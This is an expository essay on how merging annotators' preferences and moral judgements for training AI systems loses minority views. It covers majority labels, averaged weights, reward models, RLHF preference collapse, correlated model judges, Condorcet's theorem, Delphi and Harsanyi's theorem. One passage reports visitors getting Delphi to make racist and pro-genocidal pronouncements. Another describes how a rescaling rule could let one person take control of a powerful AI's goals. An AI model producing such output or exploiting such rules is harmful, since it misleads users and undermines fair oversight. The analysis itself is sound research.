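Three crowdworkers labelled each of the 20,148 posts in HateXplain, a dataset for detecting hate speech, as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 49% of the posts in the training set. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained a language model on only the majority labels to examine the effects of discarding the dissenting ones. The model correctly classified 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of disputed ones, and 29% of its predictions on disputed posts matched a dissenting label.

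Training on the proportions of votes raised that last figure only to 31%. A version with a separate predictor for each of 106 annotators also reached only 31%, because it averaged their predictions at the end. Its accuracy on disputed posts fell to 55%, but accuracy here means agreement with the majority, so the drop isn't evidence that it served dissenters worse.

Merging can also discard popular responses. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that for 79% of the prompts in its data, at least one other response met the same majority threshold as the winner. Training only on the winner would ignore these other responses.

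Who is in the majority depends on whom developers recruit. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. After adjusting for other traits, the researchers estimated that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People within a group also disagreed a good deal. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Recruiting a few more members of a group therefore doesn't guarantee that the data will include the unusual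 preferences within it.

Ali and colleagues then merged the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven models on each version.

| Method of merging | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Majority voting clearly wasted information. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also blends dissenting ratings into the rest. The unanimous version had far less data, since raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, so the experiment measured how far each method moved the models towards one standard of toxicity, not how well they reflected the views of people with a different standard.

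### Mistakes and empty answers

Keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. Suppose everyone agrees on a comparison, but 10% of annotators click at random. Then about 5% of the labels will go against the consensus, just as they would if 5% of people held a real minority preference.

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a 1964 study in which many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback, the majority's verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The verdicts therefore depend on unreliable annotators, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily correct. A consistency filter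 also misses people who understood the question differently. For example, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

Some disagreement reflects hesitation. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found more disagreement among annotators who had gone back and forth between two responses at least twice. Missing labels can also look like disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) linked much of the apparent disagreement to one annotator who had named a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items.

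Carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, however. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that led them to their labels, and Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlights of pairs who had split between "hateful" and "offensive". In 58% of these pairs, more than half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. These people probably read the post in the same way but had different standards for what counts as hateful. With only three labels per post, though, nobody can tell whether a particular dissenter had a different standard or made a mistake.

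Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that asking each person the same question twice would separate lasting differences between people from momentary wavering. Suppose two randomly chosen people disagree on a comparison 42% of the time, and one person who answers it twice gives different answers 12% of the time. Lasting differences then account for the remaining 30 points. Letting people abstain would also show how many have no preference. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent, which fails if people remember their first answer. The researchers tested their method only on synthetic data.

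### Averaging people's models

Developers can also model each person separately and then average the models. The best-known proposal of this kind used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018. Millions of people around the world chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident involving a driverless car. For example, the car might hit a barrier and kill several young passengers, or kill two elderly pedestrians.

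The same year, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a way to turn such choices into decisions. Their method describes each outcome by a list of features and infers how much weight each person gives to each feature. A person's score for an outcome is the weighted sum of its features. The method averages everyone's weights, and the car chooses the outcome that scores higher under those averages.

Suppose 70% of people care only about how many people survive, and 30% care only about sparing pedestrians who crossed legally. Averaging their weights gives 0.7 for survival and 0.3 for legality. When the two groups disagree, the averaged weights favor the minority's choice only if its advantage on legality is more than 7/3 times its disadvantage on survival. The minority still does better than it would under a majority vote on each case, where it would lose every disagreement.

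In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied how much influence a minority keeps under averaging. They assumed that everyone within a group has the same weights, that the two groups' weight vectors have the same length, and that the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction. Under these assumptions, the angles between the weight vectors determine the minority's share of the disputed cases.

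1. Draw each group's weights as an arrow, and call the angle between the two arrows φ. A group prefers outcome y to outcome x if the difference y − x points less than 90° away from its arrow. The groups therefore disagree in a fraction φ/180° of all cases.
2. The average arrow lies between the two. If the minority's share of the population is α, the angle δ between the average and the majority's arrow satisfies tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).
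3. By the same reasoning as in the first step, the average and the majority disagree in a fraction δ/180° of all cases. Because the average arrow lies between the other two, the average agrees with the minority in every one of these cases.
4. The minority therefore wins a fraction δ/φ of the disputed cases.

When a 30% minority's preferences are at 90° to the majority's, tan δ is 0.3/0.7, so δ is 23.2° and the minority wins about 26% of disputes. At 150°, δ falls to 18.8° and the minority wins about 12.5%.

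| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 9.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 7.0% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% | 4.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

Opposite weights cancel out when averaged, so the minority loses influence where it disagrees most. Under a random dictatorship, a 30% minority would win 30% of disputes on average, whatever the angle between its weights and the majority's. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean would leave it with none. These percentages are only illustrative, because real accidents don't vary equally in every direction, but opposite weights would cancel out regardless.

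### What groups gain by misreporting

These figures assume that people report their weights honestly. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always choose a false report that makes the average match its own true weights. In the example at 90°, the minority shifts the average sideways by 0.3. If the majority tilts its report 25.4° the other way, it shifts the average back by 0.7 × sin 25.4°, which is also 0.3, so the two cancel out. The majority, who care only about survival, would have to pretend that they want the car to hit pedestrians who crossed legally, but they would then win every dispute.

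The minority can also exaggerate. Its best response is to report weights at right angles to the average, but the majority is larger and can compensate. Whenever the groups settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, they never settle. With a 30% minority, this happens once the angle between the groups' weights reaches about 155°.

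Feffer and colleagues argue informally that individuals can do this without conspiring, as long as they know the size of each group and the direction of the average. People answering an online quiz about imaginary cars have little reason to calculate this way, but it would be tempting if the weights determined who received scarce housing.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) contains the proof mentioned earlier that a reward model based on weighted sums can reverse a unanimous preference. The proof covers the standard Bradley–Terry training loss and a broad family of other losses.

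The following example is built the same way as theirs. Six responses differ in length and courtesy, both measured relative to response E. Seventy percent of the annotators give length a weight of 1 and courtesy a weight of 3. The other 30% care only about brevity and give length a weight of −1.

| Response | Length | Courtesy | Majority's score | Minority's score | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
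| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.15 |
| B | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 1.09 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.56 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

Everyone prefers F to E, the majority because F is more courteous and the minority because it is shorter. Yet training on all fifteen comparisons gives length a weight of 0.53 and courtesy 0.08, so E gets a higher reward than F.

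This happens because twelve of the comparisons are between responses of clearly different length, and the longer one wins each by 70% to 30%. A positive weight on length fits these results well, so taking courtesy into account improves the fit very little. F and E are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss. Training can likewise neglect a feature that matters greatly to a few people if that feature rarely varies much between the responses in the data.

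A reward model that could score each response independently would rank F above E. But according to Halpern and colleagues, later work extended the result to reward models more flexible than weighted sums. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that first respects every unanimous comparison, then follows the results of majority contests as far as it can. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than standard training does. However, respecting unanimity does not protect a preference that only some people hold.

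### Pushing the model towards high rewards

Even with a perfect reward model, the last stage of training can nearly eliminate a minority preference. This stage penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, and when the penalty (λ) is small, training magnifies slight differences in reward. Suppose 51% of people prefer response X and 49% prefer Y, which makes the reward for X 0.04 higher. If the starting model gives each response half the time, the trained model gives X 51% of the time when λ is 1, 60% when λ is 0.1 and 98% when λ is 0.01. With no penalty, it never gives Y. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the near-total loss of a minority preference "preference collapse".

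A strong penalty instead keeps the trained model close to the starting model, as in the example from Gölz and colleagues. If the starting model gives Y only 1% of the time and λ is 1, the trained model will also give Y about 1% of the time, although nearly half of people prefer it. Even if 60% of people preferred Y, it would appear only 1.5% of the time, so a majority's preference can also get lost this way. Xiao and colleagues checked two models that are small by current standards, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that for many pairs of responses, the starting model was much more likely to give one than the other, while their rewards were much closer.

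Their alternative replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that each response appears about as often as people prefer it, according to the reward model. In their tests, this reduced the mismatch between the models' output and the rewards by 29% and 41%.

Giving each response in proportion to how many people prefer it satisfies fewer people than always giving the most popular one. If 70% of people prefer X and 30% prefer Y, always giving X satisfies 70% of them. Giving X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time satisfies only 58%, because many people in each group get the response the other group prefers. The minority does better than if everyone got X, but most of its members still get the wrong response unless the system can tell who is asking.

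### Evaluation by averages

Tests of the finished model could reveal these losses, but an average score can hide them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Of two equally large groups, 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its overall prediction of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 points.

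The overall accuracy of 69% in the HateXplain study did not show the 22-point gap in accuracy between unanimous and disputed posts. The study also scored models against the majority label, so predicting a dissenter's label counted as an error.

The smaller the group, the less its losses affect the average. Suppose a model satisfies 90% of users in every group, and an update then makes it useless to a group making up 2% of users. If nothing changes for anyone else, overall satisfaction falls only to 88.2%.

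## Majority judgement as evidence of what is right

Losing minority views would matter less if the majority were usually right. People sometimes ask an AI system for a moral verdict, such as whether it is wrong to read a teenager's diary or which of two patients should get a kidney. Answers to such questions are judgements, not preferences. If a developer has collected thousands of them, the majority's answer can look like the best evidence available. The argument for relying on it goes like this:

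1. On a moral question, a typical person is more likely to be right than wrong.
2. People's errors are largely independent of one another.
3. The data faithfully record what people judge.
4. The majority view in the data is therefore probably right.
5. A system should recommend what is probably right.

The argument assumes that moral questions have right answers that don't depend on how many people accept them. If "right" meant "approved by most people", the majority could never be wrong, but its approval would not be evidence of anything else.

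### Condorcet's jury theorem

The strongest support for this argument comes from a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, in the same work as his majority cycles. A group votes on two answers, one of which is correct. Each of its n members is right with probability p, independently of the others. If n is odd, the probability of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

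where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. When p is above one half, P rises towards certainty as the group grows. When p is below one half, P falls towards zero.

| Chance that each person is right | 11 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | almost 100% |

With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, about 61 will vote correctly on average, and the number typically varies by about 5. The correct side loses only if it gets 50 votes or fewer, which happens about 2% of the time. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

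The theorem appeals to anyone with a large dataset because people need only be slightly better than chance. If each person is right 51% of the time, a majority of 10,001 people is right about 98% of the time.

### Errors that people and models share

People who grew up with the same schools, newspapers and religion tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that on four moral questions out of five, each person is right 70% of the time, but on the fifth a common prejudice misleads them and each is right only 20% of the time. Their average is still 60%, but a majority of 101 such people is right on only 80% of questions, instead of the 98% expected if each person were right 60% of the time on every question. The majority is almost always right on the first four questions and almost always wrong on the fifth, so increasing the group to a million people would not help.

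Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. In the example, people are right more often than not over all five questions, but their errors are correlated, because one person's mistake is a sign that the question is misleading. On the misleading question alone, their errors may well be independent, but people do worse than chance.

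Developers often use language models as judges in place of human labellers. A panel of models from different companies should be more reliable than one model if their errors cancel out, but researchers have found that models' errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel's majority was right on 72% of 1,000 items, which made it only slightly more accurate than the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

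Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/φ, which is about 2.6. Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. At φ = 0.1, 101 judges are worth about nine independent ones.

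More accurate models still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas wrong answers picked at random would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge, and these errors persisted in the vendors' more powerful versions.

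People seem to be more independent than models. Kohli estimates that ten human votes on these tasks are worth four to six independent ones. But the study took the majority answer of 100 people as the correct one, so it could not detect a mistake that most people make. The tasks also did not involve morality, where shared upbringing probably matters more than in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

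### Majorities that were wrong

When the polling company Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between Black and white people in 1958, 4% approved, compared with 94% in 2021. In Switzerland, where only men could then vote in national referendums, two thirds of voters rejected women's suffrage in 1959 and about two thirds accepted it in 1971. In each country the two majorities contradict each other, so a large majority was wrong at one time or the other. If the American majority was wrong in 1958, polling more people would only have made the wrong result more certain.

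The Swiss vote is weaker evidence about moral judgement than the American poll, because some men may have voted for what they wanted without claiming it was right.

A defender of the argument can reply that such cases are exceptions. Most people judge correctly that it is wrong to rob a friend or torture an animal for fun, and the majority may have an excellent record across the moral questions of daily life. That is plausible, but a good overall record doesn't help anyone recognise the exceptions. Neither does the size of the majority, because the American majority of 1958 was larger than many majorities that are right.

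Another reply is that later majorities corrected the earlier ones, so today's majority deserves more trust. That may be true, but people changed their minds partly because a minority kept arguing with them, and a system that gives everyone the majority's verdict could make such arguments harder to come across. Today's majority may also have blind spots that, by definition, most people would not notice.

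### Answers that change from one day to the next

The argument also requires that the data record people's actual judgements, but many people answer the same moral question differently on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated some cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time in controversial cases. Careless clicking does not seem to explain the difference, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

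A larger study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, found that 404 people changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Some participants seemed to take fewer factors into account in later sessions, while others seemed to waver at random. The later answer is better evidence of someone's judgement if they changed their mind after thinking the case over, but the earlier answer is better evidence if they were just tired in the last session. Researchers cannot tell which happened from a dataset with one answer per person.

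Random wavering weakens the majority argument less than these figures might suggest. Suppose 60% of people lean towards patient A, and everyone answers against their leaning 15% of the time. Patient A still gets 57% of the votes. Random changes narrow a majority but don't reverse it, at least in a large sample. The more serious problem is that people waver most in hard cases, where a user is most likely to want advice.

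A vote can also leave out people's doubts and changes of mind. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), asking them to imagine helping a hospital committee design rules for allocating kidneys. Four changed an opinion during the conversation, and six lacked confidence in their judgements. One participant said that the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later used it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Another said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision" after choosing patient A in a difficult comparison, which a survey would have recorded only as a vote for A.

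People can also vote the same way for different reasons. Some participants gave heavy drinkers lower priority because they expected them to take poor care of a new kidney. Others thought that people who had contributed to their own illness deserved less help. Good evidence that former drinkers look after their transplants would undermine the first reason but not the second. A survey would record both votes identically, so the pooled data would not show which ones rested on a factual mistake.

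Statistical models can also add errors. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. One thought it mattered whether a patient had children, but not whether they had one or two. A model that gives each child a fixed weight would attribute to this person a judgement they had explicitly rejected. The interviews show that a choice between two patients captures little of what someone thinks, but with only 20 participants and three comparisons each, they cannot establish how common such problems are.

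### The cost of being wrong

Even if the majority is probably right, a system should not always recommend what the majority says. Suppose most people at the shared table judge that eating meat is morally acceptable, and there is an 80% chance that they are right. If they are mistaken, ordering the meat dish is a serious wrong, while the plain dish is acceptable either way. The choice then depends on the probability that the majority is right, how serious the possible wrong is, and how much the meat-eaters would give up by ordering the plain dish.

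This kind of caution can also go too far. Someone condemns almost every action, so a system that avoided everything anyone thought wrong would have little left to recommend. But a vote count doesn't show what is at stake if the majority is wrong, so the system needs that information from another source.

### The Delphi experiment

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, released Delphi, a language model that gave a moral verdict on any situation a visitor typed in. Its developers trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. According to the original paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), they took crowdworkers' judgements unchanged from existing datasets.

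In the 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of new examples. GPT-4, a much larger model but now far behind current ones, matched 79.5% without any examples to learn from. Delphi could also take context into account. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

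Accuracy here means agreement with the crowdworkers. If most of them were mistaken about something, Delphi would have lost points for a correct answer. A model trained the same way on American opinion in 1958 would have condemned interracial marriage and been scored as accurate.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors easily got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal pronouncements, and that the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also answered that it was okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and gave a negative answer only when the amount was $15 billion.

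Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi for bias more systematically. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, producing statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, and 6.1% of those about socioeconomic groups such as poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2%, so Delphi may have treated many of the original statements as descriptions of how the world is. The test assumed that everyone has all of these rights and counted any disagreement as bias, so its moral standard did not come from the crowdworkers.

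*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an early critique by Talat and colleagues, examined where the training data came from. All the original datasets drew at least some of their text from Reddit, and three relied heavily on a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The crowdworkers supplied the verdicts, but Reddit users strongly influenced which situations the crowdworkers judged. Talat and colleagues also objected to automating moral judgement in general. They wanted machine ethics to focus on current and near-future uses of technology and to make clear who is accountable for them.

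The journal version responds to such criticism partly by claiming less. It presents Delphi as a predictor of what American participants would judge, acknowledges that these participants were mostly educated white people, and says that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on how anyone should act. It still defends learning from examples, arguing that researchers who write moral rules for a system impose more of their own values on it, and that different cultures agree on enough moral questions for a system to learn what they have in common.

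Jiang and colleagues trace their approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for moral principles in many people's judgements about particular cases. Rawls was more selective than a crowdsourcing platform, because he counted only considered, stable judgements by people with certain qualifications. He later added that principles of justice should also correct common judgements, and Jiang and colleagues accept that crowdsourced morality needs such corrections.

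Delphi's developers tested two changes to the model. The first added about 200,000 crowdsourced answers to 78,131 questions from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. This reduced the failure rate on the human rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. The second combined Delphi with ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as rules against killing and deceiving. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on difficult, morally charged questions from the website but lowered it by 2% on the Norm Bank.

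These improvements depend on more than majority judgement, because someone had to choose which gaps in the data to fill and which principles to add. Jiang and colleagues say they could have used principles other than Gert's. Their test of the combined system still treated the majority vote of five annotators as the correct answer, so it could not show whether the principles had corrected a mistake that most annotators shared.

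### Implementing norms and justifying them

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that much of this debate confuses the technical problem of making a system follow given norms with the problem of deciding what those norms should be. Crowdsourcing and RLHF are solutions to the technical problem. The training would work the same way if a panel of moral philosophers, rather than the public, labeled the examples. Learning norms from a crowd therefore does not justify them.

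A developer who wants to justify using the public's judgements needs a further argument, and the jury theorem is one candidate. Steingrüber and Baum point out that its assumptions almost never hold in practice. Some versions have weaker assumptions, but someone would still have to show that those assumptions hold for the moral questions an AI system faces.

The theorem also applies to experts. If 11 experts were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 99% of the time, slightly more often than the majority of 101 members of the public who were each right 60% of the time. There is no agreed way to measure how often either experts or the public are right about ethics.

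The theorem also assumes that moral questions have right answers, whereas many people favour democratic methods because they doubt that such answers exist or that anyone can know them. People with these doubts can still argue that a system's norms should have the consent of those who live under them, but that argument concerns who may decide and doesn't imply that the majority's view is correct.

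### Whose views count, and how

Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) explains that designers who want an AI to follow society's values must first decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

| Question | Delphi | A national election | A market |
|---|---|---|---|
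| Whose values count? | Mostly educated white Americans | Eligible voters | People with money to spend |
| How are they measured? | Judgements of short descriptions | Votes | Purchases |
| How are they combined? | By training one model on all the labels | By an electoral system | By adding up spending, so richer people count for more |

Each answer can change what "society" appears to value. The Swiss vote of 1959 might have had a different result if women had been able to take part. Some proposals for future AI would measure the values people would hold if they were better informed, which could differ from what a survey would find today. And in the shared table example, the same ratings can lead to three different dishes.

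Designers cannot leave these decisions to the majority, because there is no majority to consult until they have made them. They could hold a vote on the voting procedure, but they would first need to decide who may vote and how to count the votes. Baum concludes that the designers must make the initial choices on other grounds. Some of these choices are still better than others. For example, the argument that women should have a vote because they live under the same laws does not depend on how many men accept it.

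Someone could also change the majority itself. In Baum's most extreme example, a group kills everyone who disagrees with its ethical views. A system designed to follow the values of everyone now alive would then follow the killers' views, and such a system might give people a reason to kill. Less extreme methods include asking loaded questions, spreading disinformation and making it harder for some people to vote. Baum observes that past genocides of Indigenous peoples have already left their values underrepresented in any count of the living.

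The jury theorem does not prevent this, because it takes the existing voters as given. Designers also cannot forbid all attempts to change people's values, because teaching ethics is one such attempt. Baum argues that they need a separate ethical standard to distinguish good influences from bad ones, and that this standard cannot come from the aggregate values, which those influences have already shaped.

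## When following majority preference wrongs a minority

A majority's preference can matter even when it is no evidence of what is right. Ten friends choosing between two films don't have to establish which is better. If six want one and four want the other, showing the film the four want would give each of them more influence than each of the six. Following the majority therefore seems to treat everyone as an equal.

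May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, gave this idea a mathematical form. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, which List states as follows:

- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity:** the result depends on the votes, but not on who casts them.
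- **Neutrality:** if everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is winning or tied and some people switch to it while nobody else changes, that option wins.

To see why, suppose ten people vote and split 5 to 5. Under anonymity, only the number of votes on each side matters. If everyone switches sides, the count is still 5 to 5, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it can only be a tie. If one person then moves to X, positive responsiveness makes X the winner by 6 to 4, and further moves to X cannot change that.

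The theorem explains the appeal of majority rule, but it also shows that the rule ignores more than strength of preference. Neutrality rules out any presumption against an option, even if the option is to hurt somebody. List mentions that a jury may be justified in breaking neutrality by requiring a supermajority to convict, because the law presumes innocence. The theorem's conditions also take people's votes as given, whatever produced them.

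### How strongly people care

Suppose six people rate option X at 6 and option Y at 5, while four others rate X at 0 and Y at 10. Majority rule picks X, although the ratings total 36 for X and 70 for Y. Choosing X instead of Y gives each of the six 1 point more and each of the four 10 points less.

A supporter of majority rule can answer that such results even out over time, which can happen when the majority is made up of different people on different questions. Suppose five people vote on many questions, and each is equally likely to take either side, independently of the others. Each gets the result they want 69% of the time under majority rule, compared with 60% if a randomly chosen member of the group decides. List describes a general result of this kind, the Rae–Taylor theorem. But if the same four people always vote together against the same six, the four lose every time.

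The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. List credits Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) with showing that when stakes differ, the rule that maximises total utility gives people votes in proportion to their stakes. In the example, X gets 6 votes and Y gets 40, so the group chooses Y, as it would under the sum rule.

The best-known argument for maximising a total comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that, in a common modern version, has three premises:

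- Each person ranks gambles as expected utility theory requires. This is the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
- The group's ranking of gambles follows the same theory.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

The group must therefore rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof using two people's preferences over fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann also likes apples, and Bob likes strawberries.

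1. Compare two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them a coconut. In the "separate" toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.
2. In both tosses Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so they are equally good for the group.
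3. Let the outcome with two coconuts have a value of zero. A coin toss is worth the average of its two results. The apple and strawberry together must therefore be worth exactly as much as the apple alone plus the strawberry alone.
4. When only Ann's fruit changes, the group's ranking follows hers, so the apple adds Ann's utility for it multiplied by a fixed weight. The strawberry likewise adds Bob's utility multiplied by a weight for Bob.

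An egalitarian can object to the second step, because the "together" toss never leaves one person with a treat and the other with a coconut. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that the axioms are so basic that anyone who wants a separate term for equality should give it up. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to build an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.) But an egalitarian already disagrees with one of the premises, so this argument only restates the dispute.

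Amartya Sen also objected that utility in the theorem reflects which gambles are good for people and need not be proportional to how well off they are. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5, but if one has 10 and the other has none, the sum is about 3.2. A group can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and still give priority to people who are badly off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links attitudes toward inequality with attitudes toward risk. If a moderate life for certain is better for a person than a gamble on double or nothing, an equal distribution of well-being is also better than an unequal one with the same total.

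The theorem doesn't determine the weights either. In the example with X and Y, X would win if each of the four counted for less than 15% as much as each of the six. A group could therefore meet all three premises and nearly ignore the minority. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, which holds that it makes no difference which person has which level of well-being. This principle makes sense only if one person's well-being can be compared with another's.

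### Comparisons between people, and one person who takes control

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, proposes to compare people by empathy. A judge imagines living in each of two people's circumstances, with that person's attitudes, and asks which position they would prefer. He admits that nobody can do this without some bias, but expects that different judges will usually reach similar conclusions.

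Rough comparisons are often enough. In the example, Y has the larger total unless a point matters more than six times as much to each of the six as to each of the four. But when the totals are close, as with the 75 to 71 at the shared table, the judge's own sympathies could easily decide the result.

Developers may prefer a formula that needs no judge, such as the rescaling from 0 to 1 described earlier. But with only two options, this gives each person a 1 for the option they prefer and a 0 for the other. The sum rule is then equivalent to majority rule, and X wins by 6 to 4.

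Another formula rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance over all the options. The online essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, which is about the goals of powerful AI systems, describes how this could let one person take control of such a system. That person, Bob, values exactly one outcome and is indifferent between all the others. His utilities hardly vary, so the formula scales them up by a large factor. With N options and the variance set to 1, the gap between his favourite and everything else becomes N/√(N − 1), or about √N. For someone who considers half the options good and half bad, the gap is 2.

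| Number of options | Bob's gap after rescaling | Opponents he can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | About 500 |
| 10²⁰ | 10 billion | About 5 billion |

When there are few options, Bob has only somewhat more influence than other people. But a very powerful AI could arrange the world in far more than 10²⁰ ways, and Bob would then get his outcome even if billions of people thought it the worst possible. The essay finds the same flaw in two related formulas. Rescaling from 0 to 1 avoids it, because no gap can then exceed 1.

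### When people want others to fare badly

The same essay imagines a group in which 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like the other 49% to suffer as much as possible. A system that always picks the option that beats every other by majority must then make the 49% suffer, even though the 51% barely care.

Taking the strength of preferences into account helps protect a minority. If 51 people gain 0.1 points each from a plan and 49 lose 10 points each, the plan fails under the sum rule because the losses total 490 and the gains total 5.1. But the rule gives less protection to a smaller minority. Suppose ten colleagues ask an assistant to plan a party, and nine of them would enjoy a prank that humiliates the tenth. If each of the nine gains 1 point and the victim loses 8, the sum rule favors the prank by 9 to 8.

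Philosophers have long used such cases against utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority who find the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If enough people feel this way, removing the minority would increase total welfare.

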